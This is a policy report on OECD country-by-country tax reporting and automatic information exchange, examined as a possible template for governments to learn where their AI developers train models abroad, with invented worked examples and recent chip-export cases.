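# Country-by-country tax reporting and automatic information exchange as a model for disclosing AI computing done abroad

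## Profits booked abroad and AI models trained abroad

Country-by-country reporting is an international tax arrangement for large multinational groups, meaning companies in several countries that are under common ownership and reported in one set of consolidated accounts. Each year the group's top company, called the ultimate parent, files a form showing where the group earns money, employs people and pays tax. Its tax authority then passes the form to the authorities of other countries where the group operates. This is called automatic exchange because the authority sends all such forms routinely, without waiting for requests. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that writes much of the world's tax guidance, published the design in 2015, and the reporting requirement has applied to financial years since 2016.

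An AI developer can also rent chips in another country's data centre and train a model there, and its own government may learn little about it. No international rule seems to require country-by-country reporting of such computing, and there seems to be no published proposal to adapt the tax-reporting system to it.

### Profit shifting

Profit shifting means booking profit in low-tax countries rather than in the countries where the group has the staff, assets and sales that earned it. In an invented example, a group sells a medicine through two companies, one in Country A and one in Country C. Each makes a profit of $100 million a year, taxed at 25%. The group then transfers the patent to a third company in Country B, which has ten employees and a tax rate of 5%. The company in B charges each of the other two $80 million a year to use the patent. That charge counts as a business cost, so A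 and C can each tax only the remaining $20 million.

| Company (tax rate) | Profit before, $m | Tax before, $m | Profit after, $m | Tax after, $m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (25%) | 100 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| C (25%) | 100 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| B (5%) | 0 | 0 | 160 | 8 |
| Whole group | 200 | 50 | 200 | 18 |

The group's tax bill falls by $32 million, though no laboratory, factory or customer has moved. Much profit shifting like this is lawful. The arm's-length principle in tax rules requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would agree on. But a unique patent has no comparable market price, so the group can probably find an expert to defend the $80 million figure. The OECD has estimated that such strategies cost governments $100–240 billion a year, or 4–10% of global corporate income tax revenue.

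Before 2016, Country A's tax authority had the books of the company in A. They showed an $80 million payment to a sister company in B, but not that the sister had ten employees and $160 million of profit, or that the company in C was also paying it $80 million. The group's consolidated accounts were little help because they seldom split profit and tax by country. A's authority could request information from B's under a tax treaty, but only about a particular taxpayer it had reason to suspect. B's authority had no reason to volunteer anything, because it was collecting $8 million in tax that it would not otherwise have had.

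International Tax Review's *Action 13* says the resulting imbalance of information between companies and tax administrations can be acute. Action 13 is the part of the OECD's project on profit shifting that created the country-by-country report. The OECD's *Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting, Action 13* (2015) states the modest aim of helping administrations judge risk and decide where to send their auditors. For the invented group, the form would give Country A's official a line listing Country B, ten employees and $160 million of profit. That line would be a good reason to open an audit, though it would not settle what the patent is worth.

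### Training compute and the laws that count it

The models behind chatbots are very large sets of numbers. Training repeatedly runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts those numbers to correct its errors. The work is simple arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, and each step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of operations used to train a model is its training compute, which grows with the size of the model and the amount of data.

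*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of AI's ingredients to govern. Data, algorithms and finished models are intangible, and people can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects made by a handful of manufacturers, and large-scale training often needs thousands of them in one data centre with a large electricity supply. Compute is also measurable, and the performance of general models improves fairly predictably as the amount of compute increases.

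Those properties explain its appeal to lawmakers. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten million billion billion operations) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, unless its developer shows otherwise. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reporting above 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Training compute is only a proxy for danger. Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialised systems achieve impressive results with far less compute, and better algorithms get more out of each operation.

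Both thresholds apply wherever the chips are, so a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the European threshold in Malaysia just as it does in France. But a regulator is less able to check a run abroad. At home, it can ask for legal powers to demand the data centre's records, send inspectors and look at the electricity bills. Abroad, only the country hosting the data centre can authorise an inspection, and the rental records belong to a compute provider (a company that owns AI chips and rents out their use) under another country's law. Even the provider may not know what its customer is doing, since *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor workloads.

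The home regulator, meaning the authority of the country where the developer's ultimate parent is based, can always order the parent to answer questions. But it has no second record to check the answers against.

### Training runs and chip rentals abroad

The best-documented cases involve Chinese developers. The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but for four years its rules left Chinese companies largely free to rent the same chips elsewhere. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report, cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres across South-East Asia. They said such training had grown steadily since April 2025, when Washington moved to restrict the H20, a chip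 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The Chinese company typically leases a data centre that a non-Chinese company owns and runs. Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance responded to requests for comment.

Tan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recounts a Wall Street Journal report of November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was renting remote access to around 2,300 of Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and using them to train systems for finance and science. A month later Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200 chips, also from the Blackwell generation.

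Tan considers INF Tech's cluster large enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. The legal thresholds, however, are lower than the computation needed to train a new frontier model. If each Blackwell chip sustains about 10^15 operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its rated peak, 2,300 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days and 15,000 chips in about eight. These estimates cover only what the hardware could do; neither company has published what it ran.

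Training data can also be moved abroad without crossing a network. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that Chinese engineers took hard drives full of training data into Malaysian data centres and trained models on the restricted chips there.

Journalists with inside sources uncovered most of this, and their accounts sometimes conflict. The Financial Times's sources said DeepSeek was an exception and trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans. A year later Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips (Business Standard, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia may not export Blackwell chips to China,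 so if he is right, the companies either rented them abroad or obtained smuggled ones.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity at the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the institute also called this capacity hard to measure, because providers rarely disclose who their customers are or how much capacity each one uses, and the Chinese companies disclose very little.

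The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports an estimate by the French investment bank Natixis of China's share of data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Natixis linked 32% of live capacity to China through known owners and tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which means the bank could not identify the users of nearly a third of the capacity.

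Co-location adds to the difficulty. Natixis classes 84% of the region's data centres as co-location sites, where a customer installs its own servers in someone else's building. The landlord can meter the electricity without knowing much about the chips. If the customer rents out its servers, the landlord is one step further removed from the company training the model.

Host governments have not filled the gap. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, although people in the industry think about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49% of services, so it may well know more about Malaysian data centres than the Malaysian government does. The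 Vanguard USA, a small outlet and the only source for this, reports in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This requirement would not cover their tenants.

The United States has instead used export controls on chips. Since 19 November 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will supply a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign-owned or foreign-based companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's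 older H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate repeated by The Vanguard USA. Exporters should also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that red flag before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the new rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority and notes that the bureau had earlier lobbied for a new statute granting that authority.

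Chinese companies reacted quickly to the rule. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites three people who said the companies were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad in the week before it. By early December, three of the largest were moving their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (Reuters, 2026). The South-East Asian rentals of 2025 and 2026 may prove to be a peak.

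In all these cases, the United States is the government seeking information, and it bases its claim on being the source of the chips. Alibaba and Tencent's home regulator is in Beijing, and how much Beijing knows about their training runs abroad is not public. The cases therefore show that large-scale training abroad happens and that outsiders struggle to measure it, but not that a home regulator no longer knows what its own developers are doing.

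American developers could create that problem for Washington. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would take part in a one-gigawatt computing cluster that the Emirati company G42 is to build in Abu Dhabi, though the announcement does not mean that training has begun there. The November rule mainly exempts American companies abroad. Chips for US-parented companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need no licence if the exporter or whoever passes them on reports the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For the United Arab Emirates, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a licence requirement with an exception for preapproved entities. These provisions can give the bureau a record of where chips arrive, which is different from a record of what they then compute.

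### One likeness and one difference

The invented medicine group and a developer that trains abroad pose much the same problem. In each case, one management knows about the whole operation, while each government has records only of what happens on its own territory. The company need not have broken any law. The host country gains a little tax in one case and investment in the other, so it has little reason to ask hard questions or pass on the answers. The American chip rule, like the tax system, also classifies companies by their ultimate parent.

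But a company can move profit by signing a contract that transfers a patent from Country A to a company in Country B, which needs little more than an office and a bank account. Computing needs chips and power at a physical site. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would draw about four megawatts, and somebody had to ship them to Indonesia, install them and connect them to the grid. If a developer claimed that a training run had taken place in a country with no suitable data centre, an outsider could in principle find out that the claim was false. Tax authorities have no equally simple test for where a profit belongs.

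Chips and power lines show that a data centre exists and roughly how large it is. Identifying whose model is training inside, however, depends on leases and customer accounts, which are paper records, like those of profits booked abroad. According to Tan, a developer can obscure whose model it is by spreading one run over several clusters, renting through anonymous shell companies, or hiding its internet address behind a virtual private network.

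Suppose developers had to file compute reports, which break down a company's AI computing by country, and governments exchanged them automatically, as they now do with tax reports. Would this let the home regulator see offshore compute, the AI computing that companies under its authority use in other countries?

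## What a country-by-country report contains and who files it

### From accounting proposal to tax form

In January 2003 Richard Murphy, a British accountant, published a draft international accounting standard that would have required companies to disclose their turnover and tax for each country in their annual accounts. He wrote it for the Association for Accountancy and Business Affairs, a British campaign group. The Tax Justice Network, an organisation against tax havens that started the same year, took up the idea. In *How country-by-country reporting exposed tax havens* (2025), a post on his blog, Tax Research UK, Murphy recalls that the draft also covered the number of staff and the value of physical assets in each country, including vans, computers and desks. Staff and buildings show roughly where a company does its work, so a reader could compare them with where it books its profit.

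Many people thought country-by-country reporting was utopian, and it made little headway for ten years. Then in June 2013, at their Lough Erne summit in Northern Ireland, the leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, called on the OECD to develop a common template for major multinationals to report to tax authorities country by country. That September, the OECD and G20 countries adopted a 15-point plan against profit shifting, and Action 13 of the plan dealt with this reporting. The OECD published a first version of the form in September 2014. Its *Guidance on the Implementation of Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting* (February 2015) settled when reporting would start, which groups would file, and in what order governments could demand the form. The final Action 13 report came later that year.

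Murphy's standard was for published accounts, but the Action 13 form goes to tax authorities, which must keep it confidential. In 2021 the European Union adopted a law that makes large groups publish a version of the figures, although for countries outside the EU it requires separate figures only for certain listed tax havens.

### Three layers of documentation

The OECD's 2015 report describes three documents: the master file, the local file and the country-by-country report. The country-by-country report contains much less detail about individual transactions than the other two.

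The master file describes the whole group's structure, businesses, patents and other intangible property, internal lending, and financial and tax position. It covers the supply chain of the five largest products, plus any other product that brings in more than 5% of turnover. It also lists the important intangibles and the companies that legally own them. For the medicine group described earlier, it would show that the company in Country B owns the patent.

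The local file differs from country to country. It sets out the local company's significant transactions with related companies abroad, the amounts, and its argument that the prices satisfy the arm's-length principle. The medicine group's local file in Country A would describe the $80 million yearly payment for the patent and defend the price. Companies give both files directly to each tax authority concerned.

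The country-by-country report contains only totals for each country, not individual transactions, and governments disagreed about this when they negotiated it. Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, most of which host subsidiaries of foreign groups rather than head offices, wanted the report to show payments of interest, royalties and service fees between related companies. They said they needed those figures to judge risk and had difficulty getting information about the worldwide business of groups based elsewhere. Other countries thought the shorter form struck the right balance between that need, the cost to companies and the danger of misuse. Governments adopted the shorter form and promised to reconsider it by the end of 2020. The items from the 2023 reports that the OECD adds up in *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2026) still do not include the three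 kinds of payment.

### The three tables

The first table has a line for each country in which the group has a company resident for tax, however small the business there. On each line the group enters the combined figures of its companies in that country:

- **Revenue**, split into sales to unrelated parties (customers outside the group) and to related parties (other companies in the group), with the total. The medicine group's patent fees would appear as related-party revenue in Country B.
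- **Profit or loss before income tax.**
- **Income tax paid**, meaning the cash that left the companies during the year, and **income tax accrued**, meaning the tax due on that year's profit. The two can differ a good deal, for example when a company settles a bill for an earlier year.
- **Stated capital**, roughly what shareholders paid in for their shares, and **accumulated earnings**, the past profits that the companies have kept rather than paid out as dividends.
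- **Number of employees.**
- **Tangible assets** other than cash, such as buildings, machines and stock.

The list leaves out intangible assets such as patents. Counting them as a sign of real activity would make a company that does little more than own a patent appear active.

In the second table, the group names every company covered by each line of the first and ticks its main activities from thirteen categories, which include research and development, manufacturing, sales, holding or managing intellectual property, internal group finance, holding shares, and "dormant". If a company is incorporated in one country and resident for tax in another, the group must give both. Companies with no tax residence anywhere go under a separate "stateless" entry. The country on the form therefore depends on tax law and may not be where the company's staff work.

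The third table is a blank space for explanations. Groups use it, among other things, to describe where their figures come from. This matters because Action 13 lets a group take its figures from the consolidated accounts, from each company's own statutory accounts or from internal management accounts. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) has had a section on describing these sources since 2019.

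Companies value that freedom. When Australia was preparing a public version of the report based on audited consolidated accounts, a head of tax at the Japanese bank Nomura asked the Australian Treasury to allow local accounts as well. Shroff (2024), in *Representation for Australia Public CbCR*, argued that using a different source from the one used for the OECD form would be extremely costly and slow. The Australian draft favoured audited consolidated figures because readers can reconcile and verify them. A tax authority using the OECD form may be comparing profits calculated under different national accounting rules.

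### An invented group on the form

Suppose a group makes hearing aids. Its parent company, laboratory and largest market are in a country called Home. Its factory is in a country called Works. A third country, Hub, is what the OECD's statistics call an investment hub, a country whose stock of inward foreign investment exceeds 150% of its yearly output. The group has one company there, with 12 employees. It owns the patents, buys the hearing aids from the factory, and sells them to the parent company and to distributors elsewhere. Income tax is 25% in Home, 20% in Works and 5% in Hub. The first table of the group's report, turned on its side, would look like this:

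| €m, except employees | Home | Works | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from unrelated parties | 700 | 100 | 400 |
| Revenue from related parties | 40 | 520 | 360 |
| Total revenue | 740 | 620 | 760 |
| Profit before income tax | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| Income tax paid | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Income tax accrued | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Stated capital | 100 | 80 | 5 |
| Accumulated earnings | 200 | 60 | 900 |
| Employees | 2,400 | 5,600 | 12 |
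| Tangible assets other than cash | 150 | 400 | 1 |

Hub has 82% of the profit and 0.15% of the employees. Its accumulated earnings equal more than five years of after-tax profit at the current rate, so the arrangement is probably not new. In the second table, the official in Home would see one company in Hub, ticked for "holding or managing intellectual property" and "sales, marketing or distribution".

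The figures would stand out even among companies in hubs. Revenue in Hub is about €63 million per employee. In the OECD's 2023 figures, the median is about $1.8 million in investment hubs and $477,000 in high-income countries. Related companies provide 47% of Hub's revenue, compared with a median of a little over 30% for hubs.

But one of those signs also appears at the factory, where 84% of revenue comes from related companies. A high share is normal for a factory that makes goods for its own group, and the OECD warns that it can have commercial reasons.

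Hub's profit could also have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the company there bought the patents from an outside inventor ten years ago, at a fair price, when nobody knew whether the device would work. Its 12 employees might be the people who chose to take that risk and still decide which research to fund. A large part of the profit may then belong in Hub. Or perhaps the laboratory in Home invented the device, the parent sold the patents to the company in Hub for very little a year before the device went on sale, and the 12 employees keep the books. The form could have the same figures and ticks in both cases. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the contract, the price and the records of who made the decisions, and would probably have to argue at length about what the patents were worth when the company in Hub bought them.

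The official would also have to check what the profit figure includes. If the hub company owns shares in the group's other companies, part of its reported profit may be dividends they paid it. The OECD says its statistics may overstate profits because the same money can appear first as a subsidiary's profit and then as its owner's.

Under Action 13's rule of appropriate use, a tax authority may use the report to assess risk and as a basis for further questions, but not to calculate a tax bill by formula. The OECD says the report alone "does not constitute conclusive evidence" that prices inside a group are right or wrong. Home, for example, has 30% of the group's employees, but it may not use that share to claim 30% of the group's €220 million profit. That would let it tax €66 million instead of the €20 million that the parent company declared, and collect an extra €11.5 million. A government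 whose tax office sends such a bill anyway has promised to concede the point when the other government contests it.

### Who files, and where

Normally, the hearing-aid group's parent company files one report a year with the tax authority in Home. The deadline is a year after the group's financial year ends, so the 2025 report is due by 31 December 2026. Home's authority then passes it to the authorities in Works and Hub. The figures are therefore old by the time foreign officials can read them. According to the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting for tax purposes*, the first reports covered 2016 and the first exchanges took place in June 2018.

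If Home has no reporting law, the group can nominate another of its companies as a surrogate parent to file in the parent's place. If it picks the company in Works, Works receives the report and passes it to Hub and any other country entitled to it. The OECD's February 2015 guidance would have moved the duty automatically to the country of the next parent company down the chain. The final version of Action 13 refers instead to a designated member of the group.

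The last resort is local filing, in which a country demands the whole report directly from the subsidiary on its territory. The European Union's rules, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, allow this in only three situations. In the first, the parent's country does not require the parent to file. In the second, the parent's country has a tax treaty with the subsidiary's country but no working competent authority agreement, a more detailed arrangement on what the two tax administrations will send each other and when. In the third, there is a "systemic failure", meaning broadly that the parent's country has an agreement but persistently fails to send the reports. The European Commission (2016) therefore defined the company that files to include the ultimate parent, a surrogate parent or a local subsidiary.

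If a group's parent is in a country with no reporting law, thirty subsidiaries could each have to file the same form with a different authority. Appointing a surrogate to file for the whole group can avoid much of this repetition.

These conditions can leave a country with no way to get a report. Suppose Home obliges the parent to file but has no tax treaty of any kind with Works. Home has no legal channel for sending the report, and Works cannot demand it locally because none of the three conditions applies. The Tax Justice Network's (2020) flow chart of the steps a country must follow to get a report includes a box for countries that cannot obtain it.

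Murphy objected to this in June 2015, when the OECD published its model laws and agreements. He pointed out on his blog, Tax Research UK, that the G8 leaders had asked for reports to tax authorities, in the plural, and had mentioned developing countries, many of which lacked the necessary treaties. Under the OECD's design, he wrote, one authority could question the group about its form while the others had to go through slow treaty procedures.

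The advantages of filing with one authority are that the group fills in only one form and the parent's government can withhold the report from countries that do not protect its confidentiality or that base tax bills on it. Filing directly in every country would give up most of that control. But filing with one authority disadvantages countries with few treaties, which often find it hardest to get the information any other way.

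Some countries have adapted the filing order. In Viet Nam, for example, local filing does not follow the Action 13 standard, according to the OECD's *Country-specific information on Country-by-Country reporting implementation*. If a foreign parent has to file at home, its Vietnamese subsidiary should obtain a copy of the report by the date the subsidiary's own tax return is due and be ready to provide it on request, subject to some exceptions.

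### The €750 million threshold

A group must file if its consolidated revenue in the previous year was at least €750 million, or a near equivalent in its own currency at January 2015 rates. For example, a group with consolidated revenue of €625 million in 2015 did not have to report for 2016. Consolidated revenue leaves out sales between companies in the same group, so the hearing-aid group's is the €1,200 million it receives from outside customers, although the totals on its form add up to €2,120 million.

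The OECD chose the threshold to balance the burden on companies against the benefit to tax authorities. It believed the threshold would exempt about 85 to 90% of multinational groups, while the groups still filing would control about 90% of corporate revenue. Both can be true because most multinationals are much smaller than the largest few thousand. The OECD did not show the calculation in its report.

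Tax Research UK's *The EU's country-by-country reporting proposal will do nothing to stop multinational corporations* (2016) criticised a leaked European plan for public reports partly because it kept the same threshold and so exempted 85–90% of multinationals. If the OECD's estimate of revenue is right, that percentage makes the omission sound larger than it is, but the estimate covers the world as a whole. A group with €600 million of revenue is minor by that measure and may still be one of the largest taxpayers in a small economy, whose government will receive no report on it. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to profit shifting, since a software company with modest sales can have more profit to move than a supermarket chain with large ones. A group can also try to stay just below the threshold.

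There are almost no exemptions for groups above the threshold. Action 13 allows none for particular industries, for investment funds in general or for unlisted companies. The only special rule for shipping and other international transport is that, where a treaty gives one country the sole right to tax the income, the group reports that income under that country alone.

The governments planned to reconsider the threshold in 2020, and it is still €750 million. About 120 countries and territories now have a reporting law, and the OECD says practically every group above the threshold has to file.

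The 2026 statistics cover over 9,400 groups for the 2023 financial year. Of these, 2,098 have their parent in the United States, 937 in Japan and 836 in China, together about two-fifths of the total. The median country has 68 groups. The full number of filers must be somewhat higher, because 44 of the 109 jurisdictions with compulsory reporting that year sent the OECD no statistics, many of them because they receive too few reports to publish totals without exposing individual companies. The number of groups reporting through their parent's country rose from 3,628 for 2016 to 8,985 for 2023, but in the first year filing was only voluntary in some countries and fewer countries supplied data.

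Surrogate parents filed 342 reports for 2023, less than 4% of the total. Countries gave the OECD details of 306 of these reports, in which group revenue averaged $10.7 billion, almost the same as for American groups.

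## How tax authorities exchange the reports automatically

### Exchange on request, spontaneous exchange and automatic exchange

Tax treaties provide for three kinds of exchange. In exchange on request, the only kind Country A could count on in the medicine example, an official who suspects a taxpayer names them and explains why the information matters to a tax case. The OECD (2015) told the G20 that all jurisdictions had committed in 2009 to exchange bank information on request, and called this a major breakthrough.

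In spontaneous exchange, a tax authority that finds information useful to another country sends it without being asked. This used to depend on an official noticing the information and choosing to send it. Governments now require it for certain tax rulings, in which a tax authority tells a company in advance how it will tax an arrangement. An authority that issues such a ruling must send information about it to the countries concerned. According to Transfer Pricing News' *OECD publishes peer review reports on harmful tax practices*, 113 jurisdictions fully meet the standard for these exchanges, and reviewers made 46 recommendations to the other 26.

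Automatic exchange doesn't depend on suspicion or discretion. Two governments agree in advance on a class of records and a timetable, and then each sends the other every record in that class. In the hearing-aid example, Hub's tax office no longer decides whether to tell Works, where the factory is, about the company with 12 employees. But foreign officials also receive confidential figures about thousands of groups that have done nothing wrong, so governments attached conditions to the exchange of country-by-country reports.

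### One report, from Home to Works

Tax secrecy laws normally stop an authority from showing a company's return to foreigners, so Home needs a treaty that permits it. The usual one is the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, which the OECD and the Council of Europe drew up in 1988 and opened to all countries in 2010. It covers all three kinds of exchange but leaves the procedure for automatic exchange to a separate agreement. Two countries can instead rely on their own double tax treaty, or on a tax information exchange agreement, a shorter treaty that deals only with information and is often signed with a low-tax territory. European Union members exchange the reports with each other under a 2016 directive.

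The further agreement is the competent authority agreement. A competent authority is the office that a treaty names to deal with its counterpart abroad, usually part of the tax administration or finance ministry. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting Implementation Package* (2015) gave governments a model reporting law and three model agreements, one each for the Convention, double tax treaties and information agreements. Most governments chose the multilateral version, which is based on the Convention and avoids separate negotiations with each partner. RegFollower, a tax news service, reports that 31 countries signed it on 27 January 2016, including Malaysia, Nigeria and Switzerland. By 29 May 2026 it had 115 signatories.

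After signing, each country must still notify the OECD that its reporting law is in force and that it can protect the data, and must name the partners it wants. Home and Works begin exchanging only when the Convention is in effect in both countries and each has named the other. The OECD describes the same matching step for the agreement on bank accounts. A country can offer to exchange with every country that qualifies, or it can leave a particular country off its list, in which case the exchange between those two never begins.

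The OECD calls each match an activated relationship. When Nigeria activated its relationships, it could send reports to 48 jurisdictions and receive them from 54, according to Orbitax's *OECD Updates Activations of Exchange Relationships for CbC Reports*. The difference is probably due to countries that send reports but do not receive them.

Once the match exists, Home's authority checks the hearing-aid group's report for countries where the group has companies resident for tax or taxable branches. It sends the whole report to its partners among those countries. Works therefore sees the line for Hub, with its €180 million of profit and 12 employees, even if Hub has never sent Works anything. The system is useful against profit shifting in large part because the country where the profit ends up does not have to cooperate. However, the group's own form determines who receives the report, so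 if the group left a country off, that country's tax office would not get it.

Tax authorities send the report as an XML file, a text format that labels each figure, so software in Works can read a report from Home without anyone retyping it. The OECD publishes the labels that all countries use, and the authorities agree on how to encrypt the file.

Under the competent authority agreement, Home must send the report within 15 months of the end of the group's financial year, or within 18 months in the first year of exchange. Home must therefore send the group's 2025 report by 31 March 2027, three months after the filing deadline. An official in Works who opens it that April will see sales made 15 to 27 months earlier. The longer first-year limit is why exchanges began in June 2018, 18 months after the end of 2016.

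### What a receiving country must promise

A country that wants to receive reports must meet three conditions: confidentiality, consistency and appropriate use.

Confidentiality means protecting a foreign group's report at least as well as the treaty requires for other tax information. The OECD's 2015 package includes a questionnaire on a country's confidentiality rules and data safeguards. Reviewers also rely on the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, an international body that assesses whether tax administrations can keep exchanged data safe. If it finds weaknesses, it gives the country an action plan. The Global Forum does not publish the results because they describe tax offices' internal systems. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a company has to trust that foreign tax offices will keep its report safe.

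Consistency means that the country requires its own large groups to file, using the standard form and threshold. It may not add items, such as the royalty and interest payments that several countries wanted, or exempt its own companies while collecting reports on foreign ones. A country that hosts only subsidiaries must therefore pass a law on parent companies before it can receive any reports.

The rule on appropriate use bars tax administrations from calculating tax bills from the reports. Reviewers ask how each administration makes its staff comply, for example whether it has written instructions and controls access to the reports. Since 2015 the OECD has widened the use of the figures by letting multinational groups rely on them for a temporary simplification of the global minimum tax.

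If an authority breaks the rules on secrecy or use, it should report the breach to the OECD secretariat, which informs the other parties. A partner can then suspend exchange by written notice, after consulting that authority. The suspension takes effect at once and lasts until the problem is fixed. A partner can also suspend exchange if an authority repeatedly fails to send reports on time. A government can leave the agreement, or end it with one partner, by giving 12 months' notice.

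Suspension can stop only future reports, so most of the protection has to come from the checks made beforehand. The rules on local filing make suspension somewhat more effective. If Home stops sending reports without good cause, Works may treat this as a systemic failure and demand the report from the factory company, but it has no such right if Home stops because Works leaked earlier reports and Home follows the agreement in suspending them.

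### The yearly peer review

Governments in the Inclusive Framework, the group of countries that has committed to the OECD's standards on profit shifting, review each other's compliance every year. The first review, published in May 2018, covered 95 jurisdictions and dealt mainly with their laws. The second dealt with the exchange and appropriate use of reports, and every later review has covered all three areas.

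The ninth and latest review, which the OECD published on 19 October 2026, covers 142 jurisdictions, according to OECD's *Country-by‑Country Reporting* (2026). The eighth, in September 2025, covered the same number. OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country by country reporting* (2025) counted more than 4,900 bilateral relationships for exchanging reports at that point, compared with over 4,300 in March 2024. It also found that countries with a reporting law had mostly written it in line with the standard. EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* (2025), a briefing by the accounting firm, gives the numbers behind that judgement:

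| Finding in the September 2025 review | Jurisdictions, out of 142 |
|---|---|
| Reporting law in place | Over 120 |
| Competent authority agreement in place | 101 |
| Confidentiality assessed, no action plan needed | 107 |
| Enough evidence of measures for appropriate use | 89 |

The totals are rising. IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* lists 115 jurisdictions that had a law and 93 that had an agreement a year earlier. But 53 of the 142 had not yet satisfied reviewers on appropriate use, the condition that matters most to companies worried about formula-based tax bills. Some of these may simply have sent too little information, since reviewers can count only what a government documents.

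Reviewers told 22 jurisdictions to introduce or finish their reporting rules and recommended specific improvements to 27. Including recommendations left over from earlier years, 58 had at least one outstanding. These include China, France, India and the United States, so a country can have an outstanding recommendation and still be in the system. The review carries no fines, but countries have reason to comply because the results are publicized and a partner may hesitate to match with a country that has failed the review.

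Russia and Belarus did not take part in the 2025 review, and the OECD reprinted Russia's 2021 report and Belarus's 2022 report. The Cook Islands, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Samoa also did not take part. Each had either joined the Inclusive Framework too late or confirmed that it had no parent company above the threshold and would not require local filing.

### Countries that only send, and countries that get nothing

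Under the multilateral agreement, a country can register as non-reciprocal, meaning it sends reports but does not receive them. Austria marks such partners in its official list. According to Orbitax's *Austria Updates list of countries and jurisdictions*, the list had 103 countries and territories at 31 March 2026, and Anguilla, Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas and Bahrain were among those that only send. Qatar activated relationships with 47 jurisdictions on the same terms. Greece's 2026 list also marks the United Arab Emirates and the Cayman Islands as non-reciprocal.

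Many of these places have had little or no tax on company profits, so their officials would have no use for the reports they received but would still have to store them safely. If these places only send reports, they can meet their obligations without building systems to receive them. This doesn't reduce what other governments receive. If the hearing-aid group moved its parent company to Hub, and Hub only sent reports, Home and Works would still get the group's report.

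The category also includes countries that are not tax havens. Orbitax's *OECD Updates Exchange Relationships for CbC Reports* records that Peru activated its relationships, with 41 jurisdictions, as a sender only. Peru taxes company profits and hosts foreign mining groups, so it would have a clear use for the reports. It may have been limited to sending because it did not meet the confidentiality standard in time. Under this arrangement, Peru had to hand over reports on Peruvian groups but received none on foreign groups.

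The 41 jurisdictions with no competent authority agreement in the 2025 review were worse off, at least as recipients of reports. Most of those the review lists as having unfinished rules are poorer countries, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The list also includes Kuwait and Brunei, so poverty is not the whole explanation.

The number of steps helps to explain this. A government has to pass the reporting law, join the Convention, sign the agreement, satisfy assessors that its computers and staff will keep the reports secure, and name the countries it wants to exchange with, which then have to name it too. A large tax administration already has most of what this requires, but a small one may have to build a secure system to receive a few dozen files a year. The OECD recognised in 2015 that developing countries might need support.

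The OECD's list of signatories shows that countries can take years to sign the exchange agreement. Benin signed in January 2026, almost ten years after the first 31 countries. Botswana signed on 9 April 2025, nine days after the cut-off date of a review that found its reporting rules unfinished.

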